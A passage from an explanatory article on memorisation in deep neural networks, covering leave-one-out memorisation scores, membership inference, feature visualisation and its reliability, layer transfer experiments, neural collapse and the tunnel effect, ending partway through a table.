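# How memorisation differs between the early and late layers of deep neural networks

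## What the claim says and the terms it needs

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", by passing it through a series of processing steps called layers. Researchers often describe the layers near the input as picking out features such as edges and colours, which would help with almost any image task. They describe the layers near the output as holding information specific to the task the network was trained on and to individual training examples. Information about individual examples matters for privacy because training sets can contain medical records and private messages, and somebody with access to a trained network may be able to work out whose records went into it.

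Interest in the subject grew after *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that ordinary image networks can fit random training labels. No general rule links a random label to its image, so a network that gets these labels right must have retained something about each image.

### A small image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cat, frog, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The training set holds 50,000 images, each labelled with its class.

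Suppose a network for this task has six layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store everything the network learns from the training set. A unit's output is called its activation. Layer 1 takes the pixels as input, layer 2 takes the activations of layer 1, and so on up to layer 6. A layer's representation of an image is the full list of activations it produces for that image.

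If layer 5 has 128 units, layer 6 needs 1,280 weights, 128 for each of the ten classes, to compute the class scores. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning treats all the layers before the last as the part that builds a representation, and the last as a linear predictor that acts on it. The step from representation to output is called the readout. Layers 1 and 2 are early layers and layers 5 and 6 are late ones, but there is no agreed border between early and late. Many papers call early layers "shallow" or "lower" and late ones "deep", "higher" or "top".

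Training begins with random weights and improves them by means of a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is for a given image. The usual loss for classification is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for an image labelled "cat", the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. The gradient contains one number for every weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves each weight in the opposite direction:

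new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.4, a training step lowers a weight by 0.04. Gradients are computed from layer 6 back to layer 1, and a step normally changes all six layers. A single unusual image can therefore change weights anywhere in the network, so the network's design alone does not determine where memorised examples are stored.

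### Memorisation as a leave-one-out test

A network that labels a training image correctly has not necessarily memorised it, since it might have got the image right anyway. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this thought into a definition. Train the network many times on the full training set and record how often it gives example *i* its label. Then remove example *i*, train many times again, and record how often the network still gives that label. The memorisation value is the difference:

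mem(*i*) = P(correct on *i*, trained with *i*) − P(correct on *i*, trained without *i*)

The probabilities reflect the chance elements in training, such as the random starting weights. "Correct" means in agreement with the label in the training set, even where that label is wrong. Here are three invented images, with 100 trainings in each condition:

| Training image and its label | Correct when trained with it | Correct when trained without it | Memorisation value |
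|---|---|---|---|
| Ship seen from the side, "ship" | 100 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 0.03 |
| Cat seen from behind in long grass, "cat" | 98 of 100 | 23 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Truck with the wrong label, "frog" | 96 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 0.95 |

The network learns to recognise the ship from other ships. It gets the cat right mostly because that photograph was in the training set. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when the value exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5, which the cat and the truck both pass. The value can fall below zero if training on an example makes the network worse at that example, but he expects this to be rare in practice.

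The definition is close to overfitting, the gap between a network's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. If the memorisation value is averaged over all examples and many random training sets, the first probability becomes the training accuracy and the second becomes the accuracy on new data, because a left-out example is new to the network trained without it. The average memorisation value therefore equals the overfitting gap (strictly, with new-data accuracy taken from a training set one example smaller). But the gap doesn't show which examples are memorised. A classifier with 100% accuracy on training images and 80% on new ones has an average value of 0.2, which could mean 10,000 fully memorised images out of 50,000 or a slight dependence on all 50,000. In the survey *SoK*, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) argue, partly for this reason, that memorisation and overfitting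 are distinct.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, list seven other definitions and find that none has been widely adopted. They also complain that many papers write "memorization" when they mean only learning or fitting. Feldman's definition at least distinguishes the ship from the cat, but it doesn't refer to layers. It gives one number for a training procedure, a training set and an example, so anyone who wants to say that layer 5 memorised the cat has to add a further test. Much of the disagreement about early and late layers comes from researchers adding different tests.

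### Wrong labels as a cheap substitute

Leaving out one example at a time takes a great deal of computation. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculate that estimating each value with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs per left-out example, or millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. They instead train each network on a random 70% of the data, so that it counts as a "with" run for the images it received and a "without" run for the remaining 30%. Even so, they trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes.

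Researchers who want to look inside one particular network usually take a shortcut by replacing the labels of some training images, often 10%, with wrong ones chosen at random. Suppose a photograph of a truck is relabelled "frog". A network trained without that photograph would hardly ever call the truck a frog, so the second probability in Feldman's formula is close to zero and the memorisation value is close to the first probability. If the network trained with the photograph answers "frog", it has memorised the label. One training run yields 5,000 examples that the network can only have fitted by memorising them, apart from a few cases such as a truck relabelled "automobile", a mistake the network might have made anyway.

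Experiments on mislabelled examples give direct evidence about wrong labels, but extending that evidence to rare, correctly labelled examples, such as the cat seen from behind, is an assumption. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) separates three reasons why an example may be hard to learn: its label is wrong, it belongs to a rare group, or it belongs to a group that is complicated to classify. A wrong label works against everything else the network has learned, because the truck photograph still has the features of a truck and training has to override them. The rare cat's label is correct, and memorising it may help the network classify other cats seen from behind. In Feldman's theory, this is why memorisation can be useful at all. A network may not handle the two kinds of example in the same layers. Changing 5,000 labels also alters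 the training of the whole network, in a way that the few natural errors in a benchmark dataset would not.

### Membership inference

A member is a record that was in the training set, and a non-member is a comparable record that was not. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to find out whether it is a member. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that knowing a patient's record was used to train a model associated with a disease can be enough to reveal that the patient has the disease. The attack relies on the network behaving differently on members and non-members. For example, a network often gives its training images higher probabilities and lower losses than new images. The simplest attacks guess "member" when the loss falls below a threshold.

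An attacker with black-box access sees only the network's outputs, here the ten probabilities. White-box access adds the weights and internal activations. An attacker needs at least partial white-box access to compare layers.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, gave the attack a standard score. Train a network on a random sample from some population. Flip a fair coin: on heads, draw a record from the training set, and on tails draw one from the population at large. Show the attacker the record and the network, and ask for a guess. Guessing blindly is right half the time, so they rescale accuracy to start from zero:

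membership advantage = 2 × accuracy − 1 = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags as members. Suppose an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members flags 700 of the members and 400 of the non-members. It classifies 700 members and 600 non-members correctly, so its accuracy is 65%. Its advantage is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, which equals 2 × 0.65 − 1.

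An average like this can hide serious leaks. An attack that flags just ten of the 1,000 members and no non-members has an advantage of only 0.01, yet it is right about every person it flags. *SoK* (Niu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of such attacks, therefore includes the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, among its measures. The non-members must also come from the same population as the members, or the attack may only be distinguishing two sources of photographs.

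Memorisation is closely related to membership. Suppose the coin decides whether the photograph of the cat in the long grass goes into the training set, and an attacker guesses "member" whenever the network answers "cat". The attacker guesses "member" 98% of the time when the photograph is in the training set and 23% of the time when it is not. The attacker's advantage is the difference, 0.75, which equals the memorisation value because both formulas subtract the same two probabilities. When a label is memorised, anyone who can see the network's answer can therefore always learn something about whether the example was in the training set.

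An attacker can infer that a record was in the training set even if the network has not memorised its label in Feldman's sense. The ship photograph has a memorisation value of 0.03 because the network classifies it correctly whether or not it trained on it. But the network might give "ship" a probability of 0.999 if it trained on the photograph and 0.95 if it did not, and an attacker who looks at the probabilities could exploit that difference.

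Neither notion involves recovering the photograph. Extraction means making a model reproduce training data in its output, which is possible with a text generator but not with a classifier that outputs only ten probabilities. Reconstruction means rebuilding a record from weights or activations. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, describe membership as a yes-or-no question, whereas extraction yields the text itself. Successful extraction shows that the text was in the training data, but a failed attempt doesn't show whether it was. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) adds that a defence against membership inference, the weaker attack, also protects against reconstruction, which is a practical reason to study it.

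### Three claims in one

The popular account of early and late layers combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim about generality is that early layers compute general features, which are useful for many tasks, while late layers compute features specific to the training task. Researchers test this by reusing layers from one network for another task, which is called transfer, and measuring how well the result performs.

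The storage claim is that the weights that make the network answer "frog" for the mislabelled truck are in layers 5 and 6. Maini, Mozer and colleagues call this a common belief in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), but studies disagree about whether it is true. A good test has to change a layer's weights and see whether the answer changes.

The claim about membership is that an attack does better on late representations and outputs than on early representations. "Better" has to mean easier here, because an attacker with the whole network and the activations of layer 2 can run layers 3 to 6 on them and get whatever the late layers reveal about a record's membership.

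In the following invented example, the claims about generality and membership hold, but the claim about storage fails. Suppose that one unit in layer 2 has come to respond to a blotch in the corner of the truck photograph and to almost nothing else. Layer 3 treats this response as it would the texture of a frog's skin, and from there on the photograph's representation resembles that of a real frog. The other units in layer 2 detect edges and patches of colour, so the layer works well when reused for another task, as the claim about generality predicts. The claim about storage fails because resetting that one unit's weights to their starting values makes the network answer "truck", whereas with a new layer 6, trained without the photograph, it would still answer "frog". Membership is nevertheless easiest to detect at the output, where the network gives a picture of a truck a 97% probability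 of being a frog, while an attacker at layer 2 must find one odd activation among thousands.

Memorised information can also be stored late without any difference in generality between layers. Suppose we take layers 1 to 5 from a network trained on a much larger and more varied set of photographs, freeze them (leave their weights unchanged), and train only layer 6 on the 50,000 images. Whatever the network memorises about those images must be in layer 6. But layer 5 is no more tuned to the ten classes than layer 1, because neither was trained on them.

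Membership, meaning whether a record was in the training set, may also be easier to detect in an early layer than in a late one. Late layers might make the outputs for all cats so similar that those for training cats and new cats agree to three decimal places, while layer 3 still shows a slight difference. An attacker would then do better at layer 3 for most records, even if the early features were as general as ever and the few memorised labels were stored in layer 6.

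## Pictures of what each layer responds to

The belief that early layers detect edges and late layers detect objects owes much to pictures. Researchers can easily display the weights of layer 1 as small images, because those weights multiply pixel values. In later layers, the weights multiply the activations of the previous layer, and viewers learn very little from seeing them displayed. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) addressed this problem by tracing a single activation, from any layer, back to the pixels that caused it.

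### From an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning that each applies small grids of weights, called filters, at every position of its input. The activations from one filter form a grid called a feature map. If the filter detects vertical edges, its feature map has high values wherever the photograph has a vertical edge. Rectification then sets negative values to zero. Some layers also apply max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Layer 1 has 96 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels.

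To examine one activation, Zeiler and Fergus ran a photograph through the network and set every other activation in that layer to zero. They then passed the remaining activation back towards the pixels, reversing one layer at a time.

They began each layer by reversing the pooling. Max-pooling discards the positions of the largest activations, so they recorded these positions during the forward pass in variables they call switches. If a neighbourhood holds the activations 1, 7, 3 and 2, pooling passes on the 7 and the switch records that it was in the second position. During reconstruction, the value passed back to that neighbourhood goes into the second position, and the other positions get zero. They then rectified the result, setting negative values to zero, because the activations they were trying to rebuild are never negative.

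Finally, the procedure runs the layer's filters backwards. A filter normally turns several inputs into one value. The transposed filter multiplies one value by each of the weights and adds each product at the position of the matching input. For example, a value of 4 contributes 2 where the weight is 0.5 and −0.8 where the weight is −0.2. Once the procedure has worked back through the layers to the pixels, the result looks like a small piece of the photograph with some parts strengthened and others missing.

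### From edges to whole objects

Zeiler and Fergus picked feature maps at random and projected each map's nine strongest activations, using ImageNet's validation photographs, which the network had not trained on. They printed each projection beside the patch of the photograph it came from.

The filters of layer 1 were mostly stripes and patches of colour. Layer 2 features responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 features to textures, such as mesh patterns and printed text. Layer 4 features were more tied to particular classes, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 features responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in various poses. The image patches alone were sometimes misleading. The nine patches for one layer 5 feature seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the feature responded to the grass behind the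 objects.

Late representations were also steadier. Shifting or rescaling a photograph slightly changed the layer 1 representation drastically and the layer 7 representation much less.

Training lasted 70 epochs, or passes through the training set. The early layers settled within a few epochs, whereas the late layers took shape only after 40 to 50. The late layers' final features responded to dogs and keyboards in photographs outside the training set, so these layers spent at least some of that time learning something that carries over to new images rather than memorising.

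### Late features did best on new datasets

Zeiler and Fergus then tested whether the features were useful beyond ImageNet. They froze the trained layers and fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to the representations of one layer at a time. They used a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a softmax classifier as probes on Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, two collections of photographs sorted by type of object. Because 44 photographs from Caltech-101 and 243 from Caltech-256 were also in ImageNet, they removed these from the ImageNet training set and retrained the network.

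| Layer | Probe | Accuracy on Caltech-101 (30 training images per class) | Accuracy on Caltech-256 (60 training images per class) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SVM | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | SVM | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | SVM | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | SVM | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | SVM | 86.2% | 65.6% |
| 7 | SVM | 85.5% | 71.7% |
| 5 | Softmax | 82.9% | 65.7% |
| 7 | Softmax | 85.4% | 72.6% |

Accuracy almost always rose with depth. The one drop, from layer 5 to layer 7 with the SVM on Caltech-101, was no larger than the margins of error. This seems to be evidence against the claim that early layers transfer best. Layer 7 beat layer 1 by 40 percentage points on another dataset, which should not happen if layer 7 were useful only for ImageNet's own classes.

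The two findings are compatible because "transfers best" can mean either that a probe can classify objects directly from a layer's features or that new layers trained on top of them can. A probe on layer 1 has to recognise a keyboard from a weighted sum of edges and colours, which is very hard however general those features are. New layers could combine the edges into something more useful, but Zeiler and Fergus didn't train any on top of layer 1. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues did train new layers in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), and found that the early layers transferred with almost no loss. So the Caltech table measures how far the network has progressed towards recognising objects by a given layer.

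The Caltech collections also resemble ImageNet, since both consist largely of pictures of single objects. PASCAL images show full scenes that often contain several objects, and on these the network's features averaged 79.0%, compared with 82.2% for the best competing method.

### Why first layers look alike

Many of the striped filters in layer 1 resemble Gabor filters, which have light and dark bands that fade away from the centre and so respond to edges of one orientation and width. Yosinski and colleagues note that such filters and blobs of colour appear across image datasets and training objectives, including some objectives that use no labels. They are so common that researchers who don't find them suspect a bug.

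Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found evidence against the idea that first layers learn to detect edges because edges help in recognising objects. They summarised a first layer by its energy profile, which measures how strongly its filters as a group respond to patterns ranging from smooth shading to fine detail. On CIFAR-10, profiles from different random starting weights had a correlation of 0.99, and profiles from two different network designs had a correlation of 0.87. Training on random labels also produced the usual profile, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the true-label and random-label profiles on three datasets. When they froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained the rest, deep networks did about as well as fully trained ones, so the usual profile is not necessary for good performance.

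They attribute the profile to gradient descent and the statistics of small image patches. For a simplified network with one hidden layer and no non-linear functions, they derived the response to a pattern *i* after *t* training steps. Leaving out constants and a small term from the starting weights, it is:

response to pattern *i* ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλ*ᵢ*²)*ᵗ*) / λ*ᵢ*

Here η is the learning rate and λ*ᵢ* is the typical strength of the pattern in the training patches. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, a pattern of strength 3, such as smooth shading, gets a response of 0.33, a pattern of strength 1 gets 1.00, and fine detail of strength 0.03 gets 0.30. The response peaks at intermediate strength because the strong pattern needs only a small weight, which it has already reached, while the weak pattern's weight has barely started to grow.

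The labels do not appear in the formula because it assumes that no single pattern is correlated with them. Chowers and Weiss found correlations near zero in CIFAR-10 and in ten ImageNet classes. Sets of filters that look different can have the same energy profile, so the formula explains the preference for medium-sized detail better than it explains the stripes.

Such regularities also appear beyond layer 1. In *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, Guth and Ménard (2024) found that from layer 2 onwards the spatial patterns in the filters are built from the same few basic shapes, whatever the dataset and even with random labels. Networks trained on different photographs differ more in how each layer combines the previous layer's feature maps, but Guth and Ménard found similarities there too, well beyond the first few layers.

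### Doubts about the backward projections

Mahendran and Vedaldi later tested, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, how much the projections depend on the chosen feature. They kept the switches from one photograph and projected the most active unit, then another unit chosen at random, then a random mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, especially those from late layers, because they depended mostly on the switches.

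Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed mathematically that with max-pooling the method partly rebuilds the input image, even in a network with random weights. In their experiments, a random network without max-pooling produced only noise, and adding max-pooling made the photograph recognisable. This fits an earlier finding in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) that the method produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network made only of convolutional layers. Training did have some effect, since a random version of VGG-16, a widely used image network, reproduced every detail of the photograph, while the trained version dropped some patches. But Nie and colleagues mostly started their projections from class scores at the output, so their results bear less directly on the features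 of layers 2 to 5 than Mahendran and Vedaldi's do.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested guided backpropagation, which builds on Zeiler and Fergus's method. When they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, the pictures hardly changed. They also trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels until training accuracy passed 95%, which requires memorisation. The pictures from these networks differed somewhat from those of networks trained on the true labels, but they still highlighted most of each digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

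*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes that verdict on guided backpropagation. It reports that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed on images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label.

The account of edges, textures and objects survives most of this criticism because it doesn't rest on the projections alone. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that a photograph that strongly excites a feature is informative about that feature even without a projection. If all nine of the strongest patches contain dogs' faces, the feature probably has something to do with dogs' faces. Zeiler and Fergus also ran a check that doesn't use switches, in which they slid a grey square over a photograph and watched a layer 5 feature map. Its activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that the projection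 had picked out, though they showed this for only three photographs.

### Pictures made by optimisation

A second group of methods starts from random noise rather than a photograph and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one unit's activation. Researchers usually call the result a feature visualisation.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that such pictures can be made arbitrary. They added a small circuit that distinguishes natural photographs from images produced by optimisation and sends the two along different paths. This let them make the pictures for last-layer units show unrelated images, including the Mona Lisa. When they scrambled the pictures for the whole last layer, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

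Geirhos and colleagues also checked a network that had not been tampered with. They fed visualisations of its last-layer units back into it and compared the activations with those for photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the layers, visualisations and photographs of the same class were about as dissimilar as photographs of different classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. The researchers recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that the hand-made constraints used to keep the images natural may introduce biases, and proposes a replacement for them.

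Similar doubts apply to language models, where researchers often look for features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings the features scored about as well for interpretability when the language model had random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the autoencoders instead, and these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. Heap and colleagues did find that in trained language models, features in later layers were less tied to single words or word fragments, while in random models features did not become more complex with depth.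 Training therefore seems to produce more abstract features in later layers, but a feature that is easy to describe is weak evidence of this.

### Why pictures do not reveal memorised records

These methods find what activates a feature most. Feldman defines memorisation as a difference between networks trained with and without a particular record, and none of these methods compares such networks. Zeiler and Fergus made their pictures of the finished network from validation photographs, which were not in the training set. Their pictures of features during training do come from training photographs, but some photograph will always activate a feature most, whether or not the network has memorised it.

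Even a search through the whole training set could miss a memorised record. If one unit responds to the blotch in the mislabelled truck photograph and to almost nothing else, the photograph will top that unit's list and look suspicious. But the network might instead store the label in small changes to hundreds of units, none of which responds strongly enough for the photograph to reach its top nine. Geirhos and colleagues proved more generally that, without strong assumptions about a unit, knowing which inputs excite it most and least is not enough to predict its response to other inputs.

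A strong response from a feature does not mean that the network's answer depends on that feature. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest layer 5 feature responded to lettering on a car, but covering the wheel harmed the classification more than covering the lettering did.

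## Transfer experiments: which layers can be reused

Transfer experiments measure how much accuracy a network loses when it reuses layers trained for another task. Yosinski and colleagues used this loss to define a layer's generality as the extent to which a network for a second task can use the layer's features. By this definition, a layer is general or specific only for a particular pair of tasks.

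### Copying layers into a new network

Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each. They trained an eight-layer network on each set and called the two networks baseA and baseB. For each *n* from 1 to 7, they then copied layers 1 to *n* into a new network, gave the remaining layers random starting weights, and trained the result on B. With *n* = 3, there are four versions:

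| Name | Source of layers 1 to 3 | Treatment of layers 1 to 3 during training on B |
|---|---|---|
| B3B | baseB | Frozen |
| A3B | baseA | Frozen |
| B3B+ | baseB | Fine-tuned |
| A3B+ | baseA | Fine-tuned |

A3B is the transfer test. If it does as well as baseB, which classified 62.5% of new photographs correctly, then the first three layers of baseA are general enough for B. If it does worse, those layers may be specific to A, or the cause may be the loss of co-adaptation, Yosinski and colleagues' term for dependence between neighbouring layers. In ordinary training all the layers change together, and layer 4 may come to depend on fine details of layer 3's output. A new layer 4 trained on top of a frozen layer 3 may never work as well with it.

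B3B is the control. Its frozen layers come from a network trained on the same photographs and the same classes, so they cannot be specific to the wrong task. If B3B does worse than baseB, the cause must be the broken co-adaptation. Writing each network's name for its accuracy, the total loss splits into two parts:

baseB − AnB = (baseB − BnB) + (BnB − AnB)

The difference in accuracy between baseB and BnB measures the loss from breaking up co-adapted layers, and the difference between BnB and AnB measures the loss from using features that suit A better than B. In a hypothetical example, baseB scores 62%, B5B 57% and A5B 55%. Transfer lowers accuracy by seven points, five from breaking up co-adapted layers and only two from features being specific to A.

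### Where the losses come from

In AnB, layers 1 and 2 transferred almost without loss, layer 3 showed a slight drop, and layers 4 to 7 a larger one. Broken co-adaptation explains most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, because the BnB control also dropped at layers 3 to 6, most of all at 4 and 5, although its layers came from the target task. Without this control, the results would look like a gradual change from general to specific features starting at layer 3. By layers 6 and 7, BnB was nearly back to baseB's level, presumably because one or two new layers are easy to train. AnB stayed low there, so specificity accounts for most of its loss at those layers.

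Co-adaptation also complicates experiments on where a network stores memorised examples. If replacing a layer makes the network give wrong answers, the original layer may have held the missing information, or the adjacent layers may not work with the replacement.

Fine-tuning removed the losses. BnB+ performed about as well as baseB, and AnB+ did better, by 1.6 percentage points on average over all seven layers. Longer training does not explain the gain, because BnB+ trained for just as long and scored 1.4 points lower than AnB+. Some benefit of having trained on A remained after 450,000 further training steps on B. The gain was slightly larger, at 2.1 points, when the new network reused five or more layers. Layers 6 and 7 are therefore a good starting point for B, even though they are specific to A, as long as training on B can change them.

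A random split makes A and B very similar. ImageNet has 13 classes of cats, for example, and each side gets six or seven of them on average. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also made the two sets as different as they could, with 551 classes of man-made things in one and 449 classes of natural things in the other. They assigned 68 doubtful cases by hand, putting pizza with the man-made things and strawberries with the natural ones. With frozen layers, the loss of accuracy at the last transferable layer was 8 percentage points for the random split and 25 for the man-made/natural split.

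Even these distant features worked better than random ones. With frozen random weights, accuracy fell quickly over layers 1 and 2 and was near chance from layer 3 on, though Yosinski and colleagues warn that other training settings might have given better results. Chowers and Weiss later succeeded with a frozen random first layer, which suggests that at least the drop at layer 1 depends on the network's design.

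The pattern also appears in networks trained on tasks that don't involve photographs. Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018), in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, trained networks with four hidden layers to compute the electric potential around a charge in a square box. Moving the charge gives a new but related task. They counted a layer as general if networks trained with the charge in different places learned similar representations there, and Yosinski's copying procedure gave consistent results. The first layer was general and later layers were progressively more specific. The third layer went from highly specific to quite general as the networks grew from narrow to medium width, so generality depended on width as well as depth.

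These networks were trained without labelled examples, using a loss that measured how far the output violated the equation and its boundary conditions. Their late layers still became specific to the task, even though there were no odd labels or rare photographs to memorise.

### Two meanings of "transferable"

Zeiler and Fergus's Caltech results showed that a layer may be a poor basis for a probe even if it can be copied into a new network without loss. This is often true of early layers.

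Raw pixels are perfectly general because they contain everything an image network could use, but a linear classifier working directly on them is poor at recognising cats. Early layers are much like pixels, because they discard little information and later layers do most of the processing.

Results from transfer tests and linear probes can be compared directly only at the end of the network. In Yosinski's experiment, the only new layer in A7B is the final one, which computes class scores from weighted sums of layer 7's activations, so A7B is a linear probe on layer 7. At layer 1, the new network has seven layers to train, while a probe has only one.

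Researchers who adapt a large network today often use a version of the copying test, leaving the early layers unchanged and training the rest. Many of these networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and pass them through a stack of similar blocks, each counted as a layer. *IRIS* (2026) fine-tuned six such networks from different starting blocks, leaving all earlier blocks unchanged. Average performance on the new tasks was best when fine-tuning started a quarter of the way up the stack for two DINOv3 models, and a tenth of the way up for an AIMv2 model. The early part can therefore be left unchanged in current networks too, but how much of the network this covers depends on the model.

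### Collapsing classes

A late layer can transfer badly because it has discarded distinctions that the new task needs. Neural collapse is an extreme form of this. Training usually continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall as the network's probabilities approach one. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this phase on seven image datasets with three types of network. They looked at the representation that feeds the readout and divided its variation over the training images into two parts:

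total variation = variation between class means + variation within classes

As training went on, the variation within classes shrank towards zero, so the representations of all training images of cats moved towards a single point, those of trucks towards another, and so on. Measured from the overall average, these points ended up at equal distances and with the same angle between every pair. The cosine of this angle approaches −1/(*C* − 1) for *C* classes, so with ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees.

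Collapsing each class to a single point is ideal for the original task, since the readout only needs to find the nearest point, but it may make the representations useless for a new task. If Siamese and tabby cats were both labelled "cat" in training and their representations have shrunk to the same point, no probe can tell them apart.

Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse on training images, and it need not occur on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, a 2022 critique of this research programme, reports that a common image network trained on CIFAR-10 does not show the same collapse on test images. Papyan and colleagues saw accuracy on new images improve as the collapse progressed, but the critique reports several settings in which more collapse on the training data coincided with worse results, both on new images from the same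 source and in transfer.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, varied the degree of collapse by changing the loss. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight times each. They then froze the networks and fitted probes for eight other image collections to the last representation before the readout. To measure how tightly the classes had contracted, they used

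class separation = 1 − (average distance within classes ÷ average distance overall)

The value is 0 if two images of the same class are as far apart as any two images, and 1 if every class has shrunk to a point. The table gives five of the nine losses and their accuracies on Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs sorted by model.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen network with a probe | Cars, fine-tuned network |
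|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (the usual loss) | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.60 | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

The networks have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but their frozen features differ greatly in how useful they are for telling cars apart. Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average probe accuracy was −0.93, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings of the losses. The usual loss gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the best features for transfer.

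The losses differ in other ways too, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of one loss, cosine softmax. When they raised it from 0.04 to 0.08, class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and probe accuracy on Cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. ImageNet accuracy stayed within a tenth of a point of 77.6%, so worse training is unlikely to explain the poor transfer.

Almost all the damage was in the late layers. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained with different losses and found consistent differences in their representations only in the last third of the network. Fine-tuning changes those layers a great deal, which explains why the last column of the table is nearly constant. The average over all eight collections after fine-tuning also varied little, from 85.1% to 86.4%.

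### The tunnel effect

Compression can begin well before the last layer. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) fitted a probe for the original task to every layer of several image networks. In VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on layer 7 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. The remaining 12 layers added little accuracy but kept compressing the representations, until these varied in only about as many independent directions as there were classes. The paper calls the layers up to the 95% mark the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

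The tunnel began at layer 4 of 13 in a network without convolutions and at layer 20 of 34 in ResNet-34. Adding layers to the network without convolutions lengthened the tunnel but left the extractor unchanged. More classes shortened the tunnel. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ResNet-34's tunnel started at layer 29. The number of images seemed to matter much less. In VGG-19, the tunnel started at layer 7 for both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which has the same number of classes but far more images.

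Masarczyk and colleagues tested transfer by fitting probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes to the layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The probes were usually most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, and accuracy declined from there to the output, as the claim about generality predicts. But a further experiment casts doubt on whether the tunnel is task-specific in the usual sense.

Masarczyk and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes. They trained a VGG-19 on the first task and then on the second, keeping a copy of the extractor and the tunnel after each stage. Then they recombined the parts and tested them on the first task, using the readout trained for it:

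| Extractor from | Tunnel from | Accuracy on the first task |
|---|---|---|
| First task | First task | 92.0% |
| First task | Second task | 92.5% |
| Second task | Second task | 50.8% |
| Second task | First task | 50.7% |

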